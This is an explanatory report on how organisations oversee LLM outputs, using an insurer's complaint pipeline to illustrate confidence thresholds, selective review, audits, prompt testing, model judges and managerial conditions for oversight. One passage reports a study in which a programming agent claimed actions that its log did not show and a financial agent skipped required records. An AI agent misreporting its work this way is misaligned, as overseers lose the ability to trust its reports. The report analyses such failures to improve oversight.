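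Combining signals can help. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from token probabilities, stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" codes. On English texts, the best single measure for each language model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the combination. On short videos in 12 languages, single measures ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 and the combination from 0.66 to 0.89, but the combination did slightly worse than the best single measure for six of the nine models. Leaving out stated confidence raised the estimated cost of errors and reviews by roughly 5–15%. Most of the team works at Zefr, a company with an interest in moderation.

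These differences between tasks are too large for the insurer to rely on an AUROC from someone else's study. It needs people to label a few hundred of its own complaints so that it can measure the signal's AUROC on them and set a threshold.

### How "Trust or Escalate" sets a threshold

A threshold is the confidence score below which an output goes to a reviewer. Setting the threshold at 90% works badly as a way to get 90% agreement with people, though it is the obvious choice. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement (2026)*, such a threshold, set at 85%, missed its target in all 1,000 runs on two of four datasets.

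Jung and colleagues instead choose the threshold from human labels. They wrote for model judges that compare two texts, but the method needs only an answer, a confidence score and a human label, so it would also suit the insurer's categories. It guarantees that

P(model agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ is the threshold and α is the share of disagreement that the insurer will tolerate among the accepted answers. The procedure can be unlucky in the cases that it happens to draw for labelling, and δ is the chance of that. With α and δ both at 0.1, the insurer would get at least 90% agreement above the threshold, and the procedure would fail to deliver this at most one time in ten.

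The steps are as follows.

1. People label a random set of cases, called the calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 in their main experiments.
2. The model answers the same cases and gives each a confidence score.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, the software counts the n cases above it and the k cases among them in which the model and the people disagree.
4. It works out an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which k or fewer disagreements in n cases would still occur with probability δ.
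5. If the bound is no higher than α, the software lowers the threshold a little and repeats the count. It keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the insurer sets α and δ at 0.1. At one threshold, 200 labelled complaints qualify and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 300 complaints qualify and the model disagrees with people on 25. The observed rate of 8.3% is still under 10%, but the upper bound is about 10.8%, so the threshold fails. Without the bound, the insurer would have accepted this threshold despite a fair chance that the true rate was above 10%.

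The bound makes a large practical difference. Jung and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. Their method met the target in 90.8% of the splits, compared with 47.5% when they used only the observed rate with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.

The "escalate" in the title means passing a doubtful case to a stronger model. Jung and colleagues started with a small, cheap judge and moved up to GPT-4-turbo only when the weaker judges were not confident enough. If the last judge was not confident enough either, the system gave no verdict. This happened in 44% of cases in the summary experiment, and an insurer would have to hand such cases to people.

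Strict targets need many labels. The insurer's model is right 96% of the time, so a guarantee of 90% would be worthless to the insurer. To guarantee at most 1% disagreement with δ at 0.1, it would need at least 230 labelled complaints above the threshold and no disagreements among them.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers agreement with people, or with the majority where several people labelled a case. If the insurer's handlers all misread clause 9.2, the method will certify a model that misreads it too. A majority also doesn't settle what the customer with two policies meant. Jung and colleagues found that their system tends to decline such ambiguous cases. People agreed with one another less on the cases it declined (82%) than on those it judged (90%).

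The guarantee also applies only to the accepted cases as a whole. Agreement could be 98% overall but 80% on complaints about pet insurance, if there are few such complaints.

The most demanding assumption is that the labelled cases come from the same source as the future ones. A winter storm or a new product would break this assumption, and rewriting the prompt might too, because the new wording can change both the answers and the confidence scores. Jung and colleagues tested a change of source by setting thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but this was a mild test because the questions and the task stayed the same. The safe course is to label a fresh set after every substantial change to the prompt or model, which means a lot of labelling if the analyst edits the prompt weekly.

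Finally, disagreement has to fall as confidence rises, at least roughly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this breaks down when a judge has many options. A model choosing among ten candidate texts has to spread its probability over all ten, so a low score for the winner may no longer mean much. They aimed for 81% agreement in at least 90% of runs, but thresholds set in a single step reached it in only about 48–79%.

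In Li and colleagues' repair, the system first draws up a shortlist that very probably contains the text people would choose. It then accepts the top candidate only if it leads the rest by a large enough margin. This method met the target in more than 90% of runs for every model and dataset in the comparison, and it also accepted more cases. It still requires calibration data that resemble the later cases. The study covered preferences between texts, not categories, but an insurer with a dozen categories would be wise to check whether its scores have the same problem.

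Other follow-up work changes the confidence score or what happens to doubtful cases. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* replaces the model's own confidence with a learned estimate, which met the agreement targets more reliably. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain (2026)*, an uncertain judge first searches the web for evidence, and the system flags the case for human review if the judge remains uncertain. The researchers did not carry out that review and left the flagged cases out of the automated evaluation. Their guarantee, like that of Jung and colleagues, therefore applies only to the answers the machine keeps and does not cover how well people handle the rest.

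### The errors left after selective review

Suppose the insurer sends reviewers the least confident 10% of its complaints, which is 1,000 a month, and that these contain 60% of the 400 errors. Reviewers see 240 errors. If they catch 70% of those, they correct 168 and miss 72. The other 160 errors are in the 9,000 complaints that no reviewer opened. The number left is

400 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 232.

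Perfect reviewers would still leave the 160, so beyond a certain point better reviewers are no substitute for better selection.

In the earlier example, full review left 256 wrong answers, with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1%. At the same false alarm rate, selective review makes only about eight right answers wrong, because reviewers see just 760 right answers. It leaves 240 wrong answers in total, slightly fewer than full review, and reviewers read only a tenth as much. This result depends partly on assuming a higher catch rate for selective review. If the catch rate were 60% in both cases, selective review would leave 264 wrong answers, which is still close to 256. The false alarm rate could also be higher among doubtful cases, where a right answer is easier to mistake for a wrong one.

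The assumption that 10% of the complaints contain 60% of the errors is optimistic. The next table shows how well different signals would perform if the confidence scores of right and wrong answers both followed bell curves of the same width. Real scores won't fit these curves exactly, so the figures are only a guide.

| AUROC of the signal | Errors among the 1,000 reviewed | Errors never shown to anyone | Errors left in total |
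|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 40 | 360 | 372 |
| 0.70 | 112 | 288 | 322 |
| 0.82 | 187 | 213 | 269 |
| 0.88 | 240 | 160 | 232 |

An AUROC of 0.88 is within the range that Bachar and colleagues reported for English texts, but higher than most other results. *The First Token Knows* reports a mean AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence. At that level, the insurer would never look at nearly three-quarters of its errors.

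### Auditing the cases that nobody reviewed

The insurer doesn't know that 160 errors are hidden. To estimate the number, it has someone thoroughly check 300 complaints drawn at random from the 9,000 unreviewed ones. On average, such a sample will contain about five errors.

If the sample contains five errors, the estimated error rate is 5/300, or 1.7%, which implies 150 errors among the 9,000 complaints. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.5% to 3.9%, or about 50 to 350 errors. The manager can use this range to rule out a disastrous error rate, but not to judge whether last month was better than the month before. After a year of such audits, the insurer would have checked 3,600 complaints, and the interval for a typical month would narrow to roughly 120 to 200 errors, assuming the pipeline stayed the same all year.

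If the auditor picks cases that look interesting, the sample isn't random and the interval isn't valid. Even with a random sample, the estimate will be about 30% too low if the auditor catches only 70% of the errors, as the ordinary reviewers do. An audit therefore needs slower and more accurate checking than routine review. Ideally, two people would judge each complaint separately before seeing the model's answer.

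An audit that finds no errors is easy to overrate. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used selective review to build reference answers for 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For each item, such as the main outcome a trial measures, a human annotator and two language models each gave an answer. GPT-5 compared the three answers with the protocol, settled on a final answer and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

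Two experts then divided the 40 lowest-scoring items between them and confirmed GPT-5's decision on 35. Both also checked 24 items drawn at random from the rest and confirmed all 24. Babaeipour and colleagues, who work for the company that developed the extraction system, estimate that the resulting answers are about as accurate as if two people had annotated everything independently.

A random sample of 24 answers with no errors is too small to show that the error rate among the remaining answers is low. If 12% of them were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. When a sample of n answers contains no errors, this bound is roughly 3/n, so an error-free sample of 300 would have lowered it to about 1%.

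The study is also only weak evidence that GPT-5's confidence scores picked out the right items to check. The experts overturned five decisions, all among the 40 low-scoring items. If those five had been spread at random over the 64 items checked, all five would have been in the low-scoring group about 9% of the time, so the result could easily be luck.

### Correcting a total

A random sample can also correct the totals that managers use. Suppose the finance department wants to know what share of 10,000 complaints involve a possible refund, so that it can set money aside. The model marks 12.0% of them as possible refunds. People then check a random sample of 1,000 of these complaints. The model marked 13.0% of the sample, but people find that only 11.5% involve a possible refund.

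The model overstates the share by 1.5 percentage points in the sample, so the insurer subtracts the same amount from the model's overall figure:

12.0% + (11.5% − 13.0%) = 10.5%.

That makes 1,050 complaints instead of 1,200. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

The people's own figure of 11.5% is probably too high. By chance, the model marked 13.0% of the complaints in the sample but 12.0% of the full set, so the sample probably contains too many real refunds as well. The correction allows for this because it uses the model's answers on all 10,000 complaints.

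The corrected figure is also more precise when the model is usually right. Suppose people checked the sample of 1,000 complaints, removing 25 refund marks and adding 10. They then differ from the model on only 35 complaints, and the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The people's 11.5% alone has a margin of about 2 points. If the model were often wrong, this advantage would shrink and could disappear.

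The insurer must draw the sample at random from all the complaints. Using only the low-confidence cases that reviewers have already checked would make the correction much too large, because the model makes far more mistakes on those. A corrected total also does not help any individual customer. The insurer would know that it had marked about 150 complaints too many on balance, but not which ones, and the total would not help it find refunds it had missed.

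### Relabelling FOLIO and MALLS

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of how much checking only selected cases can reduce human work. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences paired with translations into formal logic, which researchers use to test language models. Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. They found wrong translations in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries.

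They also marked a sentence as ambiguous when, with the vocabulary fixed, it had more than one defensible translation and the translations differed in meaning. This applied to 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS ones. For example, "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not rule out a pet that is both. Working separately, the two reviewers disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS ones. They adopted a fixed reading for the common patterns but kept the ambiguity mark so that other researchers could choose differently. Setting a rule while still recording the disagreement would also suit many of the insurer's cases.

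Brunello and colleagues used these corrected answers to test a method for choosing what to review. A language model reads each sentence and its translation and returns "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (ambiguous or unsure). For "no" and "?", it also proposes a new translation. People would review the "?" cases first, then "no", then "yes". Averaged over three models and three datasets, the resulting translations were correct 93% of the time after "yes", 51% after "no" and 28% after "?".

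With the best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reviewing about 20% of the FOLIO entries was enough to make 90% of the collection correct. For MALLS, it took about 5%. Someone reviewing the original entries in random order would have had to check 76% of either collection.

The comparison with 76% overstates the benefit of the selection, because the method also rewrites translations before review, and many of the rewrites are right. Brunello and colleagues report a fairer comparison, in which Gemma translates every sentence from scratch and a person reviews the results in random order. That person had to review 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS, and the method still cuts this work by two-thirds or more. The result depends heavily on the model, however. With GPT-4o-mini, the configuration that did best overall still needed review of 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS.

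There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying these results to the insurer. First, more than four in ten entries in the original collections were wrong, so a model that questioned many of them usually did some good, but only 4% of the insurer's outputs are wrong. Second, when Brunello and colleagues ran the method on a third collection, whose translations were already correct, the rewrites introduced errors into up to 5% of them. A loss of that size could cancel out the method's gains for the insurer. The insurer should use the verdicts to choose cases for review and leave the rewriting to people.

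The reviewer in the experiment was also simulated. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error they read and corrects it properly, so 20% and 5% are the minimum shares that would need review. A real reviewer who caught 70% of errors would have to read more of FOLIO to reach the same 90%.

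## The view that people should work on prompts and tests

Correcting one output doesn't help later customers if the fault lies in the prompt, as with the missing rule on telephone cancellations. Suppose that the missing rule causes 60 of the insurer's 400 monthly errors. Reviewers who read every complaint and catch 60% of errors would correct about 36 of those 60 each month. An analyst who spends an afternoon adding the rule to the prompt might prevent most of them from then on.

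Test sets offer a similar advantage. A correction normally has no further use once the customer has her money. But if the analyst adds the complaint to the test set, the insurer can check every later prompt against that case.

Some people who build these systems already work this way. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* quotes one practitioner as saying, "If we could fix it with prompting, we did."

But a careless edit also affects every later case. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tried five versions of a prompt on two small models, with 30 test cases for each of three tasks. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract data. But when Commey added general-purpose rules to the user's message, one model went from passing 26 of the 30 cases to passing 9 on the task of answering questions from supplied documents with proper citations. The models are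 old, and Commey generated the 30 cases from a smaller handwritten set, so they are not 30 independent tests. Still, a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance, and the insurer would want to know about it before running 10,000 complaints through the new prompt.

### Experts who write the tests in advance

Bousetouane (2026) proposes the most ambitious version of this view in *Human-on-the-Bridge*. Experts write material that software then uses to test every new version of the system. They do not approve each output, as a human "in the loop" would, or watch the system run, as a human "on the loop" would.

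This material includes a description of the field and a set of "traps", situations where the experts expect the system to fail. It also includes roles for several model judges (one might check only privacy), scoring guidelines, and audit rules that specify what evidence proves a failure. A fallback policy covers what to do when the test itself breaks down.

At the insurer, a complaints specialist might write a trap in which a customer mentions a telephone cancellation in the last line of a long email and claims that someone has already promised him a refund. An audit rule might fail any draft letter that gives a payment date.

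Writing all this takes time, and Bousetouane gives a formula for the number of test runs after which it pays off:

N* = C_c / (C_h − C_e − r·C_r)

C_c is the cost of writing the material, C_h is the cost of having people review one run, and C_e is the cost of one automated run. A share r of the automated runs still needs human review, at a cost of C_r each. Suppose the insurer's specialists need 120 hours to write the material and 10 hours to review a run. An automated run costs as much as half an hour of their time, and one in five still needs a 10-hour review. The insurer then recovers the cost of the material after 120 / (10 − 0.5 − 2) = 16 runs, or about four months if the analyst changes the prompt weekly.

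The formula compares only costs. It assumes the automated test finds as many faults as the reviewers would, and that nobody has to rewrite the traps when the insurer launches a new product.

Bousetouane tested agents in finance, medicine and programming over 23,500 turns. The most convincing results came from audit rules that compare an agent's statements with the log of its actions. One financial agent was supposed to record every substantive discussion with a client, but did so only 10 times in 40. On 8 of 50 turns, a programming agent claimed to have taken an action, such as updating a note, that did not appear in the log.

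The judges' scores are harder to trust. The median was 7.76 out of 10 with the smallest judge model and 6.27 with the largest, and Bousetouane did not compare the scores with those of human experts. Bousetouane also did not run the tests without the experts' material, so it is unclear how much the traps contributed. Bousetouane is affiliated with the company behind the testing software.

The method tests a system before release. The insurer would still need its audit sample to find errors that no expert had thought of.

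### One round of prompt refinement

Diagnosing failures takes most of the skill in prompt work, which Commey describes as a loop of defining what counts as acceptable, testing, diagnosing the failures, fixing them, and starting again.

The insurer's analyst starts by collecting 80 wrong outputs from recent audits and reviewers' corrections. She reads each one and writes a short note on it. A useful note records what happened, such as "Cancelled by phone; model treated the policy as still active." A note like "Prompt unclear" isn't useful because it only guesses at a cause.

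She then groups the notes into types of failure. The counts here are invented.

| Type of failure | Cases | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignores a telephone cancellation | 22 | Add the specialist's ruling to the prompt |
| Cancellation date missing from the input | 17 | Repair the record lookup |
| Refund request comes late in a long email | 14 | Add a worked example to the prompt |
| Customer has two policies and doesn't say which | 9 | Ask the customer |
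| One-off errors with nothing in common | 18 | Leave for now |

Only 36 of the 80 errors call for a change to the prompt. An analyst who started by rewriting the prompt might have spent days trying to fix missing dates with better wording. She might also have written a separate rule for each one-off error, which would make the prompt longer and could cause errors in cases that are now handled correctly.

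She begins with the largest group and adds the ruling on telephone cancellations. She leaves the worked example for the next round so that she can see what each change does. She runs the old and new prompts on the same 200 test cases, then lists and reads every case where only one gives the right answer.

If the new prompt looks better, she tries both prompts on recent complaints she hasn't used before. She then saves the new prompt with the date, the results, the reason for the change and the exact model version, since a prompt that works with one model may fail with its successor.

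Few teams seem to be this thorough. In 15 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, the team had no fixed set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring or trials of different versions. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, one practitioner described sessions in which three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the results looked good. Another said that representatives could review outputs only about once a month, far less often than the team changed its prompts.

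### Whether the new prompt is better

Suppose the old prompt gets 184 of the 200 test cases right and the new one gets 190. (The old prompt's 92% is below the pipeline's usual 96% because the analyst has included extra hard cases.) An improvement from 92% to 95% sounds worthwhile. The case-by-case comparison looks less impressive:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 178 | 6 |
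| Old prompt wrong | 12 | 4 |

The new prompt fixed 12 cases and broke 6. The analyst can't use the other 182 cases to judge which prompt is better, because the two prompts were either both right or both wrong on each one.

If the prompts were equally good, each of the 18 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The analyst therefore needs the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 in 18 tosses. There are 262,144 possible sequences of 18 tosses, and 31,180 of them contain 12 or more heads. Counting splits in the other direction as well,

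p = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24.

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. Two equally good prompts would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, so the gain may be luck. If the new prompt had fixed 12 cases and broken only 3, that chance, called the p-value, would be about 0.035. With 600 test cases and the same proportions as before (36 fixed and 18 broken), the p-value would be about 0.02.

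The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of about seven, so a p-value of 0.24 doesn't show that the new prompt is no better. The analyst should read the six broken cases before deciding. If all six are complaints filed under "delay" that belong under "billing", she may accept them in exchange for catching 12 refunds. If they are missed refunds, she has more work to do.

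She should also run the old prompt twice and compare the two sets of answers. Commey points out that a model's answers can vary slightly even at settings meant to remove randomness. If the two runs differ on eight cases, many of the 18 changes may have nothing to do with the new wording.

Commey recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A set of that size will reveal a large drop like the one from 26 to 9, but it will often miss an improvement of three percentage points, which for the insurer would be 300 complaints a month.

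### Results that nobody can act on

The insurer's analyst was lucky that her largest group of failures had an obvious fix. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". A designer working on municipal services said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve on without knowing its cause.

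Comments from users can be just as hard to act on. One team was testing a training chatbot when a young Black woman told them it seemed patronising. The team took her seriously, but could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. In more complicated systems, the fault may not be in the prompt. A data scientist said that it could come from a combination of six components, and that finding it required a separate set of tests.

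Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies. Teams should plan evaluation from the start, by writing down how each part is most likely to fail and what they could adjust if it did. They should keep a log of what they observe and ask experts to explain why an output is wrong. They should also change one thing at a time and measure the effect before making the next change.

These suggestions come from the interviews and related work, and the researchers did not test whether they help. Changing one thing at a time suits a prompt with one obvious gap better than it suits the data scientist's problem, because a fault that appears only when two parts interact may not go away when the team changes either one alone.

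### Standards that change as people read

A test set needs agreed answers, but people may change their minds about them while labelling. Suppose the complaints specialist begins by labelling telephone cancellations "no refund", since the policy requires written notice. After reading 20 of them, she notices that the insurer's own staff told most of these customers that a call was enough, so she switches to "refund possible". Her early labels now contradict her later ones. When she corrects the early labels, the old prompt's score changes even though the prompt has not.

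People's standards change as they work with model outputs, a problem called criteria drift. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* traces the idea to *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shreya Shankar and colleagues. Criteria drift is a problem for Bousetouane's plan to have experts write everything in advance, because they may not know their own rules until they have read some outputs.

The specialist's second opinion is better informed than the first, so trying to prevent drift would be a mistake. The analyst should record each ruling with its date, review similar cases in the test set, and rescore both prompts with the new labels before comparing them.

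### Growing the test set and the prompt together

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* presents a prototype tool based on the idea that a prompt and its test set should be developed together. One example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions.

1. The tool reads the prompt and invents questions that the prompt may not settle. One customer asks how to manage a credit score while preparing for job applications, and the chatbot refuses because it takes this for a question about employment.
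2. The user marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, either by choosing one of two suggestions or by writing one. Here the reason is that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when the customer also mentions work.
3. The tool invents three similar questions, and the user labels the answers to see whether the reason holds beyond the first case.
4. The tool proposes a new line for the prompt, which the user can edit or reject.
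5. The tool adds all these cases to the test set and runs the new prompt on the whole set. A model judge suggests whether each answer is right, and the user can overrule it.

The researchers tested the tool with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea. Each wrote instructions for moderating online comments, spending up to ten minutes with the tool and up to ten with a plain prompt editor. The participants then labelled 20 real comments according to their own intentions, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions. The mean F1 score, which combines the share of bad comments the model caught with the share of flagged comments that were actually bad, was 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 without it (p = 0.02).

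People who used the tool also collected more test cases, an average of 14 compared with 8. Of the cases they added, 52% exposed a failure, compared with 27% without the tool. Nine of the 16 put concrete examples in their prompts, compared with two in the plain editor.

The plain editor offered no help from a language model, so the study can't show which of the five steps made the difference. Participants also labelled the 20 comments after using the tool, which may have changed their standards. That may not be a flaw, since 12 of the 16 agreed fairly strongly that the tool had clarified their policy, compared with 6 for the editor. But an F1 score of 0.69 still means many mistakes, and 14 test cases are far too few for the comparison the insurer's analyst needs.

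### Prompts that fit only the test

An analyst who tries many prompts on the same test set will eventually find one that scores well by luck. Suppose she writes 20 versions that would each get 92% of cases right in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best would get about 191 of the 200 test cases right, more than the apparently improved prompt above. Versions of one prompt tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. She therefore needs complaints that played no part in choosing the prompt, and once she has used those to reject a few versions, she needs new ones.

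Adding cases to the test set also helps. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) reports that the main test set for a marketing assistant grew from 59 cases to 133 over four weeks of testing. New cases came from staff using the assistant, from earlier failures and from deliberate attacks. The share of tests passed fell slightly over the 38 runs, and Maiorano argues that it would have stayed level or risen if the team had been writing tests so that the system would pass. That is reasonable, but the system could also have got worse while the tests got harder. Maiorano acknowledges that only a fixed set of tests could separate these two effects.

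The choice of prompt or model for labelling data can also change a study's conclusion, a danger that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) addresses. The insurer could face the same problem if it asked whether refund complaints are more common among customers who telephone than among those who write. Two prompts might both be 95% accurate, but if one tends to misread call transcripts, it could produce a difference that doesn't exist.

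Conclusions about the systems can also depend on which model does the scoring. Bousetouane used five judge models to compare agents built on two versions of Claude. Four gave the newer version a higher median score, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, while the smallest scored the older version 0.6 points higher. The smallest judge's result rests on a single pair of agents, so it may be a fluke, but a team using only that judge would have concluded that the upgrade made the agents worse.

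### How far to trust model judges

Rerunning 200 test cases after every edit is practical only if the marking is automated. For complaint categories, software can compare the output with the agreed label. For drafted letters, the obvious candidate is a language model that judges them.

Maiorano asked two people and a model judge to accept or reject 60 answers from the marketing assistant, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The two people agreed on 83% of the answers. That sounds high, but both accepted most of what they saw, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

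κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Chance agreement here was 74%, so kappa was (0.833 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.36.

The published agreement rates are enough to calculate how many answers each of them rejected. One person rejected 12 of the 60 and the other rejected 6, but they had only 4 rejections in common. The judge rejected 16, including 8 of the first person's 12 and 3 of the second person's 6.

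| If the correct verdicts are those of | Judge's catch rate | Judge's false alarm rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first person | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 48 (17%) | 0.44 |
| the second person | 3 of 6 (50%) | 13 of 54 (24%) | 0.15 |

The two people disagreed with each other so much that no judge could have agreed closely with both. An insurer in this position should get its specialists to agree on what makes a letter acceptable before it spends money on a better judge.

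Reviewers would also have to check about 1,600 good outputs a month if the judge wrongly rejected 17% of the insurer's 9,600 right answers. These rates come from 60 answers by a different kind of system, so the insurer's could be very different. The judge was also a Gemini model grading another Gemini model's work, which could have made it more lenient.

Even so, the judge was useful. It rejected 9 of the 40 answers that had passed the automatic checks, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off early. The automatic checks failed 20 answers, 16 of them for taking too long, a problem nobody could have seen in the text.

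Having a model check labels can improve them, though the evidence is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort what tutors wrote in 30 online maths sessions into 11 categories, such as praise, hints and prompting. The models' mean kappa against the reference labels was 0.32 without checking, 0.64 when each model reviewed its own labels, and 0.44 when a different model reviewed them.

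Some pairs of models did worse with checking than without it. The paper is inconsistent about which pairs. It describes Claude's checks of GPT's labels as harmful in one place and helpful in another, so its results are a poor guide to which models to combine.

The reference labels are a bigger problem. One of the researchers and Gemini each labelled all 1,881 messages, and any label they agreed on was kept. For the 501 messages on which they disagreed, another person chose between the two labels without knowing which was Gemini's, and picked Gemini's 53% of the time. Gemini's original labels therefore matched about 88% of the final reference. Ahtisham and colleagues see no sign that this favoured Gemini, because its unchecked labels in the experiment did not clearly beat the other models'. But Gemini did very well on its first attempt and poorly when it repeated the task, which is odd. The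 unchecked results may have been unusually bad, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking.

If the insurer asks the model to review its own answers, the analyst can test that step like any other change to the pipeline. The analyst can run the 200 test cases with and without it, then count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong.

### Prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser automates the rewriting as well. It runs a prompt on labelled examples, uses a model to analyse the errors and generate new wording, and keeps the versions that score best.

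*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) shows how a company can combine this with its analysts' work. The team used an optimiser called GEPA to improve the instructions for its model judges, which grade customer-support conversations. GPT-4.1-mini did the grading, while GPT-5.1 criticised its mistakes and proposed edits to the instructions. The team also gave the optimiser the reasons analysts had written down when labelling conversations, so that its edits would follow the analysts' thinking and not superficial patterns in the examples.

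There is some evidence that reasons help. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes a test, run before the tool was tried on people, in which simulated users followed fixed rules about which comments to allow. The prompts started at about 40% accuracy on a set of real comments. One round of automatic revision raised this to 43% without the reasons and similar cases, and to 50% with them. In a longer test, accuracy levelled off at about 59% after seven or eight rounds. Each decision was only whether a comment was acceptable, and the revised prompts still got about four in ten wrong. The experiment used small, fast Gemini models, and stronger ones might do better.

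Optimisers were rare in working systems in 2025. Of the 53 teams that told Pan and colleagues how they wrote their prompts, about five (9%) used one. Only one of the 20 case-study teams had explored automatic optimisation. Practitioners said they preferred methods that they could control and understand and that let them make changes quickly. These answers are at least a year old, and the customer-support team's use of GEPA is a single example, so it is hard to say how much has changed since.

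An optimiser saves writing time, but it makes lucky scores a bigger problem because it can try far more versions than a person can. If 500 versions were all 92% accurate in the long run and their errors were independent, the best would get about 194 of the 200 test cases right (97%). An analyst who uses an optimiser will therefore need more unseen complaints to check the result, and people will have to label them.

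## The view that oversight depends on management: authority, time and compliance

Full review, selective review and work on prompts all need people who have time to check, and an insurer that acts on what they find. Suppose a complaints handler has to clear 200 complaints in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She has 2 minutes 15 seconds for each, but a full check takes about six minutes. To reject an answer, she must fill in a form and wait for a team leader whose bonus depends on volume. The insurer can truthfully tell a regulator that a person reviews every output, but she will probably miss many errors. Only a manager can lower the target, scrap the form or give her the power to refuse an output. A better prompt from the analyst or more effort from the handler won't solve the problem.

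Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

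The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that suit the job. Those intentions can depend on management as well as character. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

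The EDPS also cites experiments that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. If an insurer keeps reminding its handlers how much refunds cost, they may stop looking for missed ones.

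Most of the paper's examples are failures of oversight. They are good evidence that oversight fails without these conditions, but they can't show how well it works when managers provide them.

### Ben Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of which were laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and the rest call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

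His argument has four steps:

1. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The policies nevertheless treat the presence of a person as a reason to allow the algorithm.
3. Agencies can therefore adopt systems that nobody would trust to work alone, and critics find it harder to object.
4. When a system causes harm, the blame falls on the person who operated it and not on the leaders who chose it.

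One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise the same worry about errors and bias that the court was trying to settle.

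Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies that made the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

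The insurer's managers could do the same on a smaller scale. They could persuade the board to accept a 4% error rate because "a person checks everything", and then discipline a handler who failed to catch a missed refund in the 2 minutes 15 seconds she had.

### Testing the oversight before adopting the system

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system before using it for high-stakes decisions. He does not want the algorithms to run without people.

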